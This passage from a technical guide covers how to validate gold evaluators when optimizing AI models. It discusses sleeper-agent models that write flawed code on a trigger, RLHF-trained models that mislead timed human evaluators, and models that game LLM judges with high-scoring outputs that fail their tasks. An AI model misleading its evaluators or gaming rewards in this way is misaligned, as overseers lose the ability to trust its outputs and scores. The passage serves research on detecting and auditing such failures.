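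A judge's accuracy also depends on what it is asked. *Tampered ML* (2026) tested language models as judges of machine-learning research and found that they often identified a methodological flaw but gave it too little weight compared with signs of care, such as specific detail. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro became more accurate when told that there was a flaw, and more accurate still when told its category. A developer should therefore ask a gold judge about each failure class separately. Since a judge asked about a specific flaw may also report flaws that aren't there, the developer has to measure both how often it misses real flaws and how often it reports false ones, using the final wording of each question.

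### Models with a planted flaw

If a property has no ground truth, a developer can create some by training a model to have a known flaw. Hubinger and colleagues, for example, trained a "sleeper agent" that writes flawed programs when a certain trigger appears in the prompt. The developer knows when such a model misbehaves and can check whether a proposed gold measurement detects the misbehavior.

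Passing this check is weak evidence, because a flaw that arises in ordinary training may look different. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) report that a probe of a model's internal activations had detected the sleeper agent's flawed programs almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.3%. A similar probe that they tuned still worked on the sleeper agent but did little better than chance on a model they had trained with RLHF. It may have failed because a model that writes a wrong program by mistake doesn't represent it as wrong in its activations.

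Failing the check is more informative than passing it. If a gold measurement misses a planted flaw, there is little reason to trust it to detect a natural flaw of the same kind, so the developer can reject it without running a stress test.

### Evaluators misled by optimized outputs

Wen and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on whether optimizing a model makes people worse at judging its output. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. One run used a reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments, and another used a reward model trained on general chatbot preferences. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs, rewarding it for passing each program's two simplest tests.

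Thirty-five hired evaluators then judged answers to the questions, with three minutes for each, and 10 hired students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. Neither group knew whether an output came from before or after training. The ground truth for the questions was the answer several people chose without a time limit, and for the programs it was the result on the full set of tests, 34 on average.

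| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds versus 540), so less effort doesn't explain their errors. When Wen and colleagues trained on the ground truth instead, correctness improved and the models misled evaluators far less often.

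If timed evaluators like these supplied the gold measurement, it could miss a large decline in correctness. Suppose half of the programs are correct before training, and students accept 80% of correct programs both before and after. At the published rates of accepting wrong programs, students would approve 55% of all programs before training. They would still approve 55% after training if the share of correct programs had fallen to 21%.

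*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, first posted December 2025) examines the original code and casts doubt on how often ordinary training has this effect. The code cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. GPT-4o estimated that this left the model without the information needed to answer 86–88% of the questions. The reward models were never given the passages. Training could therefore reward plausible arguments but had little way to reward correct answers.

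Chandna and colleagues repeated the runs that used the general reward model, this time with a newer language model, step-by-step reasoning and full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they found no over-optimization. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose. Missing text therefore explains much of the failure to learn, but maybe not all of the original result. They didn't repeat the human study, the programming experiment or the runs with the task-specific reward model. The original researchers replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators can't check everything either.

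The percentages in the table are therefore poor estimates of what normal RLHF does. They still show how far evaluators' accuracy can fall when training rewards persuasive outputs with no way to check whether they are correct. The evaluators couldn't check most answers either, because they had three minutes and a 5,000-token passage takes about fifteen minutes to read. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides separate evidence that approval can mislead. After RLHF, more than 80% of an assistant's replies received the top satisfaction rating, but all four measured kinds of misleading language had become more common.

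### Language-model judges misled by optimized outputs

The evidence that optimization can mislead language-model judges is more recent and has not faced a similar challenge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a 120-billion-parameter model as the gold judge and trained smaller judges on its scores. When the smaller judges scored outputs directly, the gold score showed the familiar rise and fall. When they also learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, the gold score kept rising, fastest after about 700 to 1,000 steps.

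A developer looking for a peak in the gold score would have found none and approved the metric. Liu and colleagues then read 100 outputs from one of these models and found that the model consistently failed to do the tasks while earning high scores. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions didn't solve the problem. A second language-model judge, which compared pairs of answers instead of scoring each separately, preferred this model to a much stronger one in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons.

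Agreement with the gold judge didn't predict this failure. One small judge scored 85.1 on a measure of agreement when trained without the gold judge's reasoning and 85.9 when trained with it. Copying the reasoning probably gave the small judge more of the gold judge's weaknesses, so a model trained against the small judge learned to produce outputs that misled both. A developer shouldn't build a metric from the gold measurement's reasoning and then certify the metric with that same measurement. People should also read a sample of optimized outputs, even if every automatic score is rising.

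Researchers reported in July 2026 that training a model against one detector can also weaken detectors that were held out of training. The developer therefore needs to remeasure a held-out detector's accuracy on the trained model's outputs.

### Auditing the gold judge after optimization

A correction calibrated on the starting model fails if the judge's error rates change. In the earlier example, suppose training lowers q₀ from 80% to 60%, while 60% of replies remain good. The judge now accepts 70% of replies, and the correction with the old rates estimates that 71% are good, which is 11 points too high.

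Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the general formula. If the error rates on the new outputs are q₁* and q₀*, the corrected share is too high by

(θ × (q₁* − q₁) + (1 − θ) × (q₀ − q₀*)) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

Training often makes outputs longer, which could cause this kind of change. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis in which three judges of web agents accepted 84–88% of successful runs among the shortest third but only 18–48% among the longest. The analysis doesn't show that length alone caused the difference.

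Their preferred remedy is a random audit. In its simplest form, the cheap judge labels every reply and careful reviewers relabel a random sample. The developer then averages the reviewers' labels minus the judge's labels on that sample, and adds the result to the judge's overall score. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of 2,000 replies, and reviewers of a random 200 overturn 20 acceptances and no rejections. The correction is minus 10 points, so the estimate is 70%. Its standard error is about 2.3 points, compared with 3.2 points from the 200 careful labels alone. Because the sample is random, the estimate is unbiased relative to the reviewers' labels however badly the judge performs.

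In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, correcting with a single pair of error rates gave estimates that were off by up to 24.5 points and never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 repetitions. Random audits kept the bias below 0.3 points. If the developer can't audit and has no calibration labels for some kinds of output, Ameur and colleagues report a range instead of a single estimate. In one of their examples, a fifth of the outputs are of a kind with no calibration labels, so the true success rate could be anywhere from 44.5% to 64.5%, and a certificate should rest on the lower figure.

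### The same gold labels used too often

Suppose a developer scores m versions of a training method on n gold-labelled outputs each and picks the one with the highest score. If a single label has a standard deviation of σ, the winner's score is too high by an average of at most

(σ/√n) × √(2 log m)

To see why, suppose each score's error, measured in units of σ/√n, is a standard normal variable. For any positive t, e^(t × largest error) is at most the sum of e^(t × error) over all m versions. Each term in the sum has mean e^(t²/2), so the expected largest error is at most (log m)/t + t/2. This bound is smallest when t = √(2 log m), where it equals √(2 log m). The proof doesn't require the errors to be independent.

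With 200 outputs and scores near 50%, the standard error σ/√n is 3.5 points. For 150 candidates, √(2 log m) is about 3.2, so the bias can reach 11 points. If all the candidates are equally good and their errors are independent, the bias averages about 9 points. With 2,000 outputs, the upper limit on the bias falls from 11 points to 3.5.

The formula assumes that the developer chooses all the candidates before seeing any scores. The bias can be far larger if earlier scores influence later candidates. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 variables, none related to the label. The analyst kept variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its accuracy on the held-out set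 was over 63%, although its true accuracy was 50%. By the formula, a developer picking the best from a fixed list would need more than 10^146 candidates to get a bias that large.

Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout, called Thresholdout, to prevent this. The developer can study one labelled set freely but can reach the held-out set only through a program:

1. For each candidate, the program calculates its average score on both sets.
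2. If the difference is below a threshold with some random noise added, the program returns only the score from the open set.
3. If the difference is larger, the program returns the held-out score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

The developer therefore learns very little about the held-out labels while the two sets agree. Thresholdout prevented the false result in the simulation, but its guarantee needs far more labels than experts could supply. For 150 candidates, an error of at most 5 points, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the published theorem requires about 5.8 million labels. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in their simulation and say that the values in the proof aren't meant for direct use. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) gives newer confidence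 bounds, but at 95% confidence they can't be tighter than about 4.5 times the threshold, or 18 points with the simulation's threshold of 4 points.

Most developers will find it simpler to choose a candidate on one labelled set and test it once on another, as in the search by automated researchers described earlier. With 200 outputs in the second set, the score has a standard error of 3.5 points but no selection bias. If the candidate fails, the developer needs fresh labels before testing a revised version.

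### A wider margin for an uncertain gold measurement

If the gold judge's error rates are known and constant, the developer can keep the estimated peak but should allow for more uncertainty around it. The earlier example assumed perfect labels, and a peak at 20 nats with a 10% standard error in α/β gave a budget of 8.8 nats. If labelling noise causes all of the uncertainty and the judge's errors shrink measured differences to 0.7 of their true size, the standard error grows to about 14% and the budget falls to 6.2 nats.

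If the error rates may change during training, the developer should calculate the worst true score consistent with the audits at each level of pressure. In the next table, experts accept 90% of good replies throughout and 20% of bad replies at the start. After that, the audits give only an upper limit on the share of bad replies accepted.

| KL divergence (nats) | Replies accepted | Highest possible acceptance of bad replies | Lowest possible share of good replies |
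|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 20% | 60% |
| 2 | 68% | 25% | 66% |
| 5 | 73% | 30% | 72% |
| 10 | 75% | 40% | 70% |
| 20 | 76% | 60% | 53% |

The acceptance rate rises throughout, but the lowest possible share of good replies peaks at 5 nats and, by 20 nats, has fallen below its starting value. The developer should set the budget from the last column, with the usual margin for sampling error. More careful audits could lower the limits in the third column and justify a larger budget.

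Some gold errors should block a certificate. If nobody can put a lower limit on the share of failures that the gold measurement detects after optimization, even thousands of clean labels can't show that failures are rare. The developer should also refuse a certificate if a credible independent measurement can't rule out an unacceptable harm, even if the other measurements look good. *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking* (2026) applied a rule of this kind. The researchers tested a trained model's records of radiograph findings with the judge used in training, an independent judge and a rule-based program. All three showed gains of 6.9% to 11.2% on a test set that the researchers read only once. But with the independent judge, an error called a false strike might have become up to 9.9% more frequent, compared with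 about 4.4% for the other two, so the model did not pass.
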